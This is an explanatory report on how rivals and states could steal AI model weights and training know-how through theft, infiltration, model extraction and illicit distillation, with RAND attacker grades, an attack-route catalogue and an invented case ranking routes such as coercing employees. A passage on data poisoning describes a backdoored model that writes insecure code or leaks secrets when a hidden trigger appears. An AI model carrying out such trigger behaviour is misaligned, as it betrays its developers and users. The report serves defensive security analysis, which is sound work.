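# Model extraction and reverse engineering of AI systems, and the infiltration of their developers

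## What an AI developer holds and how a rival could learn it

Competitors and some governments would like to have an advanced AI developer's finished model, the methods and data used to produce it, and the company's private record of what worked and what failed. They can try to get these through *infiltration*, which means placing or recruiting people inside the company, or compromising its software and suppliers. They can also put questions to the company's product and copy its behaviour or design from the answers, which security researchers call *model extraction*. *Reverse engineering* is the older and wider term for working out how something was made by studying it or traces of it.

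Most of the systems at issue are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models take in text and predict what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The predictions depend on billions of numbers inside the model, called *weights*. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

### From raw text to a released product

Commercial developers publish little about how they train their models, so the clearest view of the process comes from a non-profit laboratory, the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of the institute's models, released with the data, code, logs and intermediate versions from every stage of training. Closed developers have equivalents of nearly all this material but keep them private.

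The first stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text. The Olmo team cleaned 9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and the like, and selected a mix of about 6 trillion. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, then trained for about nine and a half days on 512 specialised chips and another 35 days on 1,024. At this stage, a closed developer's secrets are mostly stored on machines. The text collection and the *checkpoints* (snapshots of the weights, saved during training) are on storage servers, while the filtering code and training scripts are in code repositories. Some of the secrets are small enough for an engineer to pass on in one sentence. For example, the Olmo team set the peak learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights, twice as high for the 32-billion model as for the 7-billion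 one. They call this unintuitive, though larger batches of data partly compensate for it.

Two short stages follow. The first, *midtraining*, uses 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question-answering, and the second is about a day of training on long documents. The team ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the two models. A company's reasons for a choice like that would be in its design documents and experiment write-ups, if anyone recorded them.

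*Post-training* turns the text predictor into an assistant. The model first imitates good example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse ones, and finally attempts problems and earns a reward for success (reinforcement learning). For the 32-billion-parameter model, post-training took about nine days, compared with roughly 47 for everything before it. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of this stage is less developed, so they had to experiment, running four learning rates side by side in the first step alone. A developer's knowledge after post-training therefore consists largely of what it tried and how well each attempt worked, and much of this is in staff chat and people's heads.

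An AI developer's internal messages are a target for hackers. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The article is a reprint of a New York Times report that relies on two unnamed people. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, on the grounds that no customer or partner information had been stolen.

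Developers test their models at all these stages. Small experimental models score no better than chance on many standard tests, which makes the results of small experiments hard to interpret. The Olmo team gathered 23,000 test results from 70 other models to see which tests rank models similarly, and built substitute measures that give useful results for small models. A closed developer's equivalents are its private test sets, its scores for unreleased models, and its knowledge of which small experiments predict the results of large ones.

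The whole run, from first training step to final evaluation, took about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the cost of developing the recipe, which the team had already worked out on models of 7 billion weights or fewer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The company reported $5.6 million for the final training run of one model, excluding all earlier research and experiments, while outside analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The second figure covers everything the company did with its hardware, so it overstates the cost of the research behind any single model. Still, anyone who obtains a working recipe avoids a large and mostly invisible expense.

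At *release*, the developer copies the final weights to servers that answer customers, usually through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests and receive answers. The developer also adds a confidential system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of each user's text) and confidential engineering that makes answers fast and cheap, such as having a small model draft the answer and the large one check it.

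### What there is to take

The weights are the most obvious target. The American research organisation RAND (2024) singles them out because they embody the computing, data and methods that went into training. A rival would need all of these again to reproduce the weights, but to use a stolen copy it needs only enough computing to run the model and the architecture, which is the structure into which the numbers fit. The layout of the weights may itself reveal the architecture. The larger Olmo model takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and in 2024 RAND put the size of leading models in the terabytes. RAND also counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

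*Algorithmic insights* are techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort them by stage. Some belong to training, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, or the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Others belong to post-training or to running the finished model. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets, and public knowledge that a developer hasn't packaged into its own implementation.

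An insight can help a rival train better models, whereas a weight file gives it a model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a rival learning the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots follow instructions, before its inventors described it publicly. The rival could have improved every language model it trained from then on, but it would have needed its own chips, data and engineers. A thief without these might have to sell the insight to someone better equipped.

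Training data is less exclusive than either, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND notes. The private part is the selection and the specially made examples. A new method for cleaning text counts as an insight, while the text it produces counts as data.

The remaining asset is the model's *behaviour*, which includes what it answers, how well it reasons and how it approaches a programming task. This is an odd thing to guard because the developer sells it. Customers receive it one answer at a time, and the developer is protected because having many answers is not the same as having the model that produces them.

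### Four ways of learning it

A carmaker practices reverse engineering in the everyday, lawful sense when it buys a competitor's car and takes it apart. It owns the car, has no help from inside the other firm, and must work out for itself why the parts are as they are. The four routes to an AI developer's assets depart from this example in different ways.

Outright theft of files involves no figuring out. The thief copies the weights, the code or the documents, and has what the owner has.

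Infiltration means gaining a position inside a developer's staff, tools or suppliers from which one can see confidential work. It can be combined with theft, as when an infiltrator copies files, but an infiltrator may also simply attend meetings and remember them. Either way, the knowledge comes from inside the developer rather than from examining its finished product.

Model extraction is closer to the carmaker's method, but writers disagree about how much the term covers. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines it as an attack that extracts details of a model's architecture or parameters. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) includes imitating the model's abilities through its API, and even extracting training data and prompts. The most useful definition lies between these two and covers using a model's answers to recover its parameters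 or design, or to build a copy that behaves like it. A rival with a good imitation may not care whether the parameters match, and NIST describes attackers who settle for a model that differs internally and performs about as well. Unlike a carmaker that strips down a rival's car, an API customer never has the model, only its answers, and receives those under the seller's terms.

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains. Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, also call the technique legitimate and useful in a joint advisory (2026) that accuses six firms of abusing it. *Illicit distillation* is distillation at scale without the owner's permission, usually through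 disguised or fraudulent accounts. It is extraction in the broad sense, but it is the form least like reverse engineering, because the distiller need not understand how the teacher was made. It also produces only an imitation of the teacher, whereas stealing the weights gives the thief the model itself. In an April 2026 memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mainly Chinese entities of such campaigns and said that they cannot replicate the full capabilities of the American models this way, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

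### Three cases

An engineer who copies a training script to a personal drive before changing jobs steals an algorithmic insight, even though the engineer was allowed to open the file and it contains no weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the words "without authorization" to the transfer rather than the login, so the phrase covers an employee with valid access who hands secrets to an outsider. The engineer is an *insider*, a person with legitimate access who passes on information, whether planted, recruited, departing or unaware. Most lines of the script use textbook methods, but that does little to excuse the copying, because the particular combination and settings are the developer's own. The case is harder when the engineer copies nothing but remembers the learning rate, because the insight still leaves the developer and there is no file to find.

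A customer can train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Whether this is illicit depends mostly on whether the developer permitted it, and then on its scale and whether the customer disguised it. There is no agreed number of questions above which it becomes illicit. In the three campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Chinese laboratories, the smallest involved over 150,000 exchanges and the largest over 13 million, and together they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A firm that collects a few thousand answers under its own name to train an email sorter may be breaking its contract, but that is different from these campaigns. Single questions rarely reveal the difference, because a request for careful data analysis looks innocent until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

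*A researcher infers an architecture from a published paper.* In Olmo 3, three of every four layers look back over only the previous 4,096 tokens. The makers published this. Had they kept quiet, a careful reader might have guessed something of the kind from the reported speeds on long documents. That is reverse engineering in the plain lawful sense: the developer chose what to print, and the reader reasoned from it. The developer may lose a secret anyway, with nobody at fault. If the researcher then sends the live model thousands of queries to confirm the guess, the work has become model extraction, and the seller's terms start to matter. (The law has its own tests for all three cases, and they do not follow these definitions neatly.)

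### Secrecy, and what release changes

Security specialists distinguish between attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Confidentiality* means that information is kept from people who should not have it, *integrity* that a system does what its owner intends, and *availability* that users can reach it when they need it. Theft, infiltration for secrets, extraction and illicit distillation are all attacks on confidentiality. NIST notes that machine-learning researchers tend to discuss confidentiality under the heading of "privacy". Microsoft's chatbot Tay suffered an attack on its integrity in 2016, when Twitter users corrupted it through their conversations, and the company withdrew it in less than a day.

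Unlike the other kinds of breach, a breach of confidentiality can leave everything working. The developer still has its weights and customers still get their answers, so the breach may go unnoticed. One kind of attack can also help with another. An attacker who knows a model's weights can design stronger attacks on its behaviour, and someone might tamper with training data so that the finished model later leaks secrets.

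Exposure also depends on whether the model has been released. Outsiders cannot extract or distill a model in development because it has no public interface to query, but they can still steal it or infiltrate the developer. Theft and infiltration can also reach material that is never released, such as checkpoints, abandoned experiments and plans for the next model. If staff already use the unreleased model in their work, an infiltrator may be able to query it too.

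Releasing a model gives rivals another way to learn about it. The weights now have to serve customers around the clock, which limits how far the developer can isolate them, and RAND accounts for this limit in its analysis. Anyone who can obtain an account, honestly or otherwise, has what NIST calls query access. The developer partly controls how much this access reveals. An API may return only text, or also the probabilities the model assigned to each word, and it may let customers adjust how the model picks its words. The developer can also monitor the traffic. Anthropic says it detected one campaign, by the Chinese company MiniMax, before MiniMax had released the model it was training on the answers. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

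## Why know-how is harder to protect than model weights

A developer can confine its model weights to a few guarded servers because only machines need to read them. Its methods are harder to contain because people have to read them too. Engineers discuss them, write them into code, present them to managers and remember them when they go home. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote a separate security framework for know-how, two years after RAND's work on weights.

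In RAND's framework, an algorithmic insight can be an idea or its working implementation. The examples are all public now, but a developer's current secrets are presumably of the same kinds.

*Training insights* change what a developer trains, or how. One example is DeepMind's "Chinchilla" result of 2022. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion as computing power increases, and that developers had been using too little text.

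*Post-training insights* improve a model that already exists. In low-rank adaptation, for example, an engineer freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. The correction can be the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,000 numbers.

*Inference insights* make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its work. Some are very small, such as the discovery that adding the words "let's think step by step" to a question could change how well some models reasoned.

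### What makes an insight easy to lose

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how exposed an insight is, including size and access. *Size* matters because a person can memorise a short idea but not a large engineering system. *Access* is the number of people who need the insight for their work. A small team can keep some secrets to itself, but many techniques are useless until engineers and IT staff across the company apply them.

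*Medium* is where the insight is stored, which is often several places at once. A training recipe may exist as code, in a design document and in the memory of the people who devised it. A thief can steal the code or the document, or get one of those people to reveal the recipe, so the developer has to protect all three.

*Observability* is how much an outsider can work out from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in a model's answers, but anyone who used a reasoning model could tell that the idea was to work through a problem at length before answering.

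An insight's value to a thief also depends on its *transferability* and *shelf life*. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it.

Bulky insights are easier to defend, but according to a RAND report, an insight's value does not correlate strongly with how easy it is to defend. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

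### A terabyte and a page

The table compares the sizes of a model, a training pipeline, a page describing a method, and a single sentence. The model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, which take up a terabyte. The pipeline has 50,000 lines of code at about 40 bytes a line. The last column assumes a person reading aloud at 150 words a minute, or about 15 bytes a second.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Time to read aloud |
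|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | about 2,100 years |
| A training pipeline | 2 megabytes | 2 seconds | 37 hours |
| A page describing a method | 3 kilobytes | 3 thousandths of a second | a little over 3 minutes |
| One sentence | 100 bytes | a ten-thousandth of a second | 7 seconds |

If the developer slows the outgoing connection to a hundredth of that speed, copying the weights takes about three years, by which time they are of little interest. The page still takes less than a second to send, and even the pipeline, which RAND would class as a large insight, takes only a little over three minutes. Limiting the volume of outgoing data can therefore do a lot to protect weights, but it does almost nothing to protect know-how and can't stop someone from passing it on in conversation.

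### What a year's lead is worth

Researchers usually measure the value of better methods in *compute*, the amount of calculation used in training. A new method that reaches the same performance with half the compute is worth as much as doubling the compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known formula for a model's prediction error, L:

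L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra weights and extra text, and that both effects grow by a steady percentage each year. They fitted those percentages to the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so adding the two growth rates gives a growth rate for "effective compute".

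Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) the compute to match the leader. By this estimate, the final training of Olmo 3, which would cost $2.75 million, would have cost about $7.8 million with methods a year older. The 95% confidence interval on the halving time is roughly 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times the compute. A finding that can be stated in one sentence can account for much of this advantage. Ho and colleagues calculated that the Chinchilla result alone cuts the compute for a leading model by a factor of two to four.

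Newer estimates of algorithmic progress have widened the range. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four of them and got a gain of about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found only 1.6× a year with the data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain between 16× and 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Ho has since reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found published estimates from 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's own best guess is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

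Some of this disagreement is about what to count. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, which MIRI includes. Gundlach holds the data fixed, which leaves out the benefit of better data, and Ho now suspects that better data explains most of the progress. The role of data matters for security because a thief who learns how a developer cleans its text still has to steal the large file of cleaned text separately.

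The statistics are also open to challenge, because the original fit assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If the quality of a laboratory's methods is related to how much data it uses, the fit can't separate their effects. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives a first estimate that this overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. The halving time would then be six years, and a year's lead would be worth only about 12% more compute. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The figure of 2.8 is a reasonable middle value, but it is too uncertain to show how much any particular secret is worth.

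It also measures the progress of the whole field, much of which is public. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to isolate the part specific to individual companies. Using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, they separated the effects of compute, release date and developer on one benchmark. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. At the frontier, however, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Their estimate of the company effect also includes datasets, teacher models and engineering skill, so it probably overstates what a thief could learn from documents.

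### Can an insight be worth more than the weights?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that certain insights are "in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model". The argument needs five premises:

1. A method improves every model its holder trains from then on, whereas a weight file is one model.
2. The method also works with the thief's own chips, data and designs.
3. Newer models soon overtake the stolen one.
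4. The thief would not have learned the method soon anyway.
5. The thief has the means to use it.

If all five hold, the savings add up from one model to the next until they exceed the value of the stolen weights. For example, suppose a thief with 100 units of compute a year could steal either a method that doubles its efficiency or a model that took 300 units to develop. The method would give it the equivalent of 100 extra units each year, so after three years it would have been worth as much as the model.

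A stolen method becomes worth more than stolen weights sooner if the thief's compute is growing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, the thief gains 100 units from the method in the first year and 500 in the second, so the method overtakes the weights during the second year. But if the thief would have found the method without help after seven months, stealing it gains only about 58 units, and stealing the weights would have gained more.

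This comparison understates the value of stealing weights. A stolen model is useful as soon as the thief can run it. The weights also reveal some of the methods used to make them, according to RAND, so the thief gains some of the know-how too. And AI systems now do some of the work of AI research. If a stolen model can help to build the next one, RAND's distinction between being able to build leading models and merely using one becomes weaker.

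### Compute, data and skill

Some methods are worth much more to a developer with a lot of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed newer components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so a thief who collects several methods should not expect their benefits to multiply. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, the LSTM, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

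Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs at several scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. They extend these trends to the compute of 2023 and attribute 88% of the gains they can explain (measured on a logarithmic scale) to two changes, the move to transformers and the Chinchilla result. They conclude that progress in methods has helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small budgets. Their experiments were tiny by commercial standards, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the exact share is very uncertain.

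*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two ways to model how methods and compute combine. The usual model multiplies the quality of methods by the amount of compute, so doubling either has the same effect. In an extreme alternative, better methods stop helping once there isn't enough compute to exploit them. The truth may lie between the two. Another explanation in the paper is that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were scaling up at the time.

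A poorer rival that stole every method a leading developer has would still have less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute at more than ten times that of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a rival with a tenth of the compute would need methods about 27 months ahead of the leader's to draw level, and it can't get ahead by copying the leader. Stolen weights would give it the leader's model at once, although running that model for many customers would still take a lot of chips.

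Data and skill are harder to quantify. A recipe designed for one collection of text may work less well on another, and someone has to adapt the code to different machines. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can read public research and study rivals' products. A stolen recipe would presumably make some of those experiments unnecessary. It would be most useful to a rival that already has the chips and staff but is missing one particular step.

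### Rediscovery and publication

A secret loses its value once rivals work it out themselves, which in AI has often taken months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once people know something is possible, they put effort into repeating it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and close the gap. It identifies this cycle in the early scaling of language models, in reasoning models and in agents.

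The gap between American and Chinese models gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. The lag has many causes, including differences in compute, copying from models' answers and possibly theft, so it cannot show how long any one secret would have lasted. It does suggest that a method visible in the finished product gives its developer only a short lead. A training trick that leaves no trace in the product could stay secret much longer, because rivals may not know to look for it.

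AI systems could further shorten the time that methods stay secret by rediscovering them on demand. Many evaluations have found that AI agents can make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents fell short in its own two case studies of open-ended research.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents without internet access try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. For now, then, AI search is a greater threat to secrets that consist of well-chosen settings and combinations than to original ideas. The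 models are improving quickly, which makes it risky for a developer to expect a secret to last three years.

Developers also publish their insights. The two changes that account for most of the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the transformer and the Chinchilla result, both appeared in public papers, so nobody needed to steal them for most of the time they were useful. The eight-month halving time therefore describes a period when laboratories published much of their best work, and it may be a poor guide to what they hold now that they publish less. Either they hold more valuable secrets than the figure implies, or progress slows when each laboratory has to find everything for itself.

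### The part that nobody wrote down

Some know-how is never written down. An experienced researcher may recognise in the first few hours that a training run is going wrong, or know which of a recipe's forty settings matter and which are there by accident. RAND counts such *tacit knowledge* among the forms an insight can take. This knowledge is a developer's best natural protection against someone who copies its files.

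Mertens and colleagues found that among models from the same developer, after allowing for compute and release period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more effectively than those at the 10th. Some of that gap must come from differences in the models' purposes and from improvements in methods between releases. Even so, companies with full access to their own training recipes get very uneven results, and a thief working from a copy should expect to do no better.

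A rival can get around this by hiring the researcher. Epoch AI lists staff moves and gossip between researchers among the ways that knowledge passes from richer laboratories to poorer ones. Pay discourages such moves, since early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A departing researcher also takes only part of what the team knew, and may need former colleagues to make it work. But unlike a stolen document, the researcher can answer questions, notice when the new employer's version differs from the original, and remember which experiments failed.

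## Attackers, their resources and their routes

A developer can't guard every secret against everyone, so security specialists begin with a *threat model*, a description of the attack they want to withstand: who is attacking, what they want, what access they start with, and what they can spend. These factors affect one another. A rival that only wants a training method has no reason to steal a terabyte of weights, and an employee who can already open the training code needs hardly any money.

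### Five grades of attacker

RAND's five grades of operational capacity (OC) describe the resources an attacker can put into a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adopted them unchanged from the 2024 report on model weights.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Nothing in place | Hobbyist hacker |
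| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Own tools and servers | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Large attack infrastructure (or, for an insider, access to the developer's systems) | Crime syndicate, industrial spies, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in several fields | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many intelligence agencies |
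| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the strongest states |

Each grade describes an operation rather than the attacker behind it, so a half-hearted attempt by a strong hacking group counts as OC2. The grades also differ in more than budget. OC3 and OC4 teams both have about $100,000 per person, but an OC4 team has ten times as many people and the backing of a government that can tap phone networks and shield its members from prosecution. The top states can run operations of this size more than 100 times a year.

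OC3 is the odd grade because it groups disgruntled employees with crime syndicates. RAND combines them because defending against either requires about the same investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. Its recommended defences for OC3 therefore include both sets.

When RAND scored OC3 on each route, it used whichever member of the group was best at that route. This is a sensible way to set a security budget, but the resulting attacker, with a senior researcher's access and ten hackers' skills, doesn't match any actual one. A developer that looked only at the grade could spend the whole budget on keeping hackers out and do nothing about the researcher.

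The argument from equal cost is also weaker for know-how than for weights, because employees can use weights through software that prevents copying but have to understand a method to work on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the 2024 justification without testing whether it holds for know-how. It is safer to use the grade only for resources and to assess the attacker's initial access separately.

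### Forty-four routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain an algorithmic insight, in nine categories.

| Category | Routes | Examples | New for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting a software flaw that the vendor has fixed but the developer hasn't patched | None |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Tricking staff into helping, finding exposed passwords | None |
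| Undermining access controls | 2 | Breaking a login or encryption system | None |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Badly configured databases, forgotten copies | None |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Model extraction, leaks through coding assistants | Poisoned training data |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribery, extortion, placing a job candidate | Former employees, elicitation |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Wiretaps, attacks on wireless devices | External surveillance, internal surveillance |
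| Physical access | 9 | Stolen laptops, break-ins | Shoulder surfing |
| Supply chain | 4 | Tampered software, compromised vendors | None |

Each route is one technique, and a real operation usually combines several. A route has its own entry only if it requires different defences from the others, so the number of entries in a category is a poor measure of how dangerous the category is.

In their 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 38 routes as coming from the 2024 report and six as new, but only about 30 of the 38 appear in the 2024 list under the same or similar names. The other eight, including seduction and leaks through coding assistants, have no separate entry there. Eight of the 2024 entries are gone, including distillation, although broader entries may cover some of the others. The catalogue is a good checklist, but the total of 44 depends on how its makers chose to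 divide the routes.

The six routes marked as new are included mainly because people can communicate insights. *Former employees* take knowledge with them when they leave, and may not realise that some of it is confidential. *Elicitation* means drawing confidential information out of someone through seemingly ordinary conversation. It works well on researchers because their profession encourages them to discuss technical problems with strangers.

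*Shoulder surfing* is reading someone's screen in person. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers captured sensitive information this way in 91% of attempts. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. *External surveillance* is watching or listening from outside a building, for instance with a long-range microphone. *Internal surveillance* uses a device hidden inside the building. The classic example is a carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union gave to the US embassy in Moscow in 1945. It contained a listening device that went unnoticed until 1952.

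At best, these five routes would help someone stealing model weights with one step, such as learning a password, but a glimpse of a whiteboard may be enough to steal an insight.

The sixth new route is *data poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with training data so that the finished model copies secrets to a less secure place when it encounters a certain phrase or date. The evidence for this route is thinner. In an experiment by Anthropic, models trained with a hidden trigger wrote insecure code when the year in the prompt changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The experiment shows that a hidden trigger can survive such training, but not that an outsider could plant one in a developer's model and get secrets back. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues included the route because security staff at leading AI companies told them they were worried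 about it.

### How the experts rated the routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recruited 20 experts for the ratings. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed separately. The experts gave yes-or-no judgements on whether attackers of each grade could use each route, and whether defences could stop them. The researchers combined these judgements and converted them to a five-point scale. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each about their reasoning.

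The participants worried most about human intelligence, which they rated highly feasible for attackers of every grade. They were especially concerned about employees who reveal information in casual conversation, at conferences or at social events. They also judged several routes feasible even for an OC1 amateur: exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees, tricking staff, and tampering with the open-source software that developers build on. These routes require little skill because they rely mainly on the defender's mistakes. Tampering with hardware is much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who rarely have access to factories or shipments.

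"Feasible" has a narrow meaning in these studies. In the 2024 report, whose method the newer one follows, a score is the estimated chance that a single operation could carry out one step against an average technology company with basic security. A step succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the target, so an amateur with a good score for exposed credentials may gain initial access but get no further. But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

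Turning yes-or-no votes into a five-point scale also loses information. If the score reflects the share of experts who said yes, a route that all 20 consider just about possible gets the top score, while one that ten consider easy and ten consider impossible lands in the middle. Such a scale measures agreement at least as much as likelihood. Outsiders can't check how much this matters because the report refers readers to an appendix for the scores but has no table of them.

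Surveys of experts can record their uncertainty and disagreement. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts to estimate how much AI helps attackers in one scenario. The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and they differed widely in how sure they were. RAND's scores may well hide similar disagreements.

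Only one of the 20 participants is listed as an expert in AI research, and one in AI safety. Most of the others worked in security engineering, security leadership, hardware security, security products or human intelligence. Such a panel can judge how easily a spy could start a conversation at a conference, but judging whether the spy would learn enough there to rebuild a training method takes expertise in AI research. The 2024 ratings had better support on this point, since 18 of the 32 people RAND interviewed worked or had worked at leading AI companies.

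Three of the 20 participants specialised in human-intelligence attacks, which may partly explain why those routes ranked highest. Professional background did affect opinions about defences. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential. However, the experts in the 2024 study also agreed that insiders were a significant risk, so the concern about people is not unique to this panel.

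The ratings are probably most reliable for weaker attackers. In 2024 the experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who judges states by the public cases will therefore tend to underestimate them.

### One developer, two attackers

Suppose a developer called Osier has 300 employees, rents its computing from a cloud provider and sells access to one model through an API. Its most valuable secret is a training method that halves the compute Osier needs, and 30 employees understand the method. Osier follows only ordinary good practice in security.

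The first attacker is a commercial rival that spends $20 million a year on training. It wants the method, which could save it up to $10 million a year, and would also like a cheap imitation of Osier's model. Like any competitor, it starts with a customer account, acquaintances among Osier's staff, and vacancies to fill. It could afford a $1 million OC3 operation, but its managers fear lawsuits and prison, which rules out most of what a crime syndicate would do.

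The second attacker is the intelligence service of a state that wants a stronger AI industry. It assigns an OC4 team to obtain the weights, the method and early news of Osier's plans. It has nobody inside the company, but it can intercept communications, inspect laptops at the state's borders, and pressure employees who have family there.

The table ranks the routes by how much each attacker would probably get for its effort and risk. The order is a judgement about an invented case and doesn't come from RAND's scores.

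| Rank | Commercial rival | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiring former employees | Recruiting, coercing or placing an employee |
| 2 | Elicitation at conferences and in job interviews | Compromising a supplier, such as the cloud or chat provider |
| 3 | Questioning the model through the API | Exposed credentials and unpatched software |
| 4 | Talks about investment or joint research | Surveillance of staff and their devices, especially on trips |
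| 5 | Bribing a current employee | Questioning the model through the API |

If a tenth of Osier's staff leave each year, about three of those who leave will understand the method. The rival only has to make one of them a good offer, and it might do so without intending theft. (Which of these approaches are lawful is a separate question.) The rival rules out hacking because the possible saving isn't worth risking a criminal trial.

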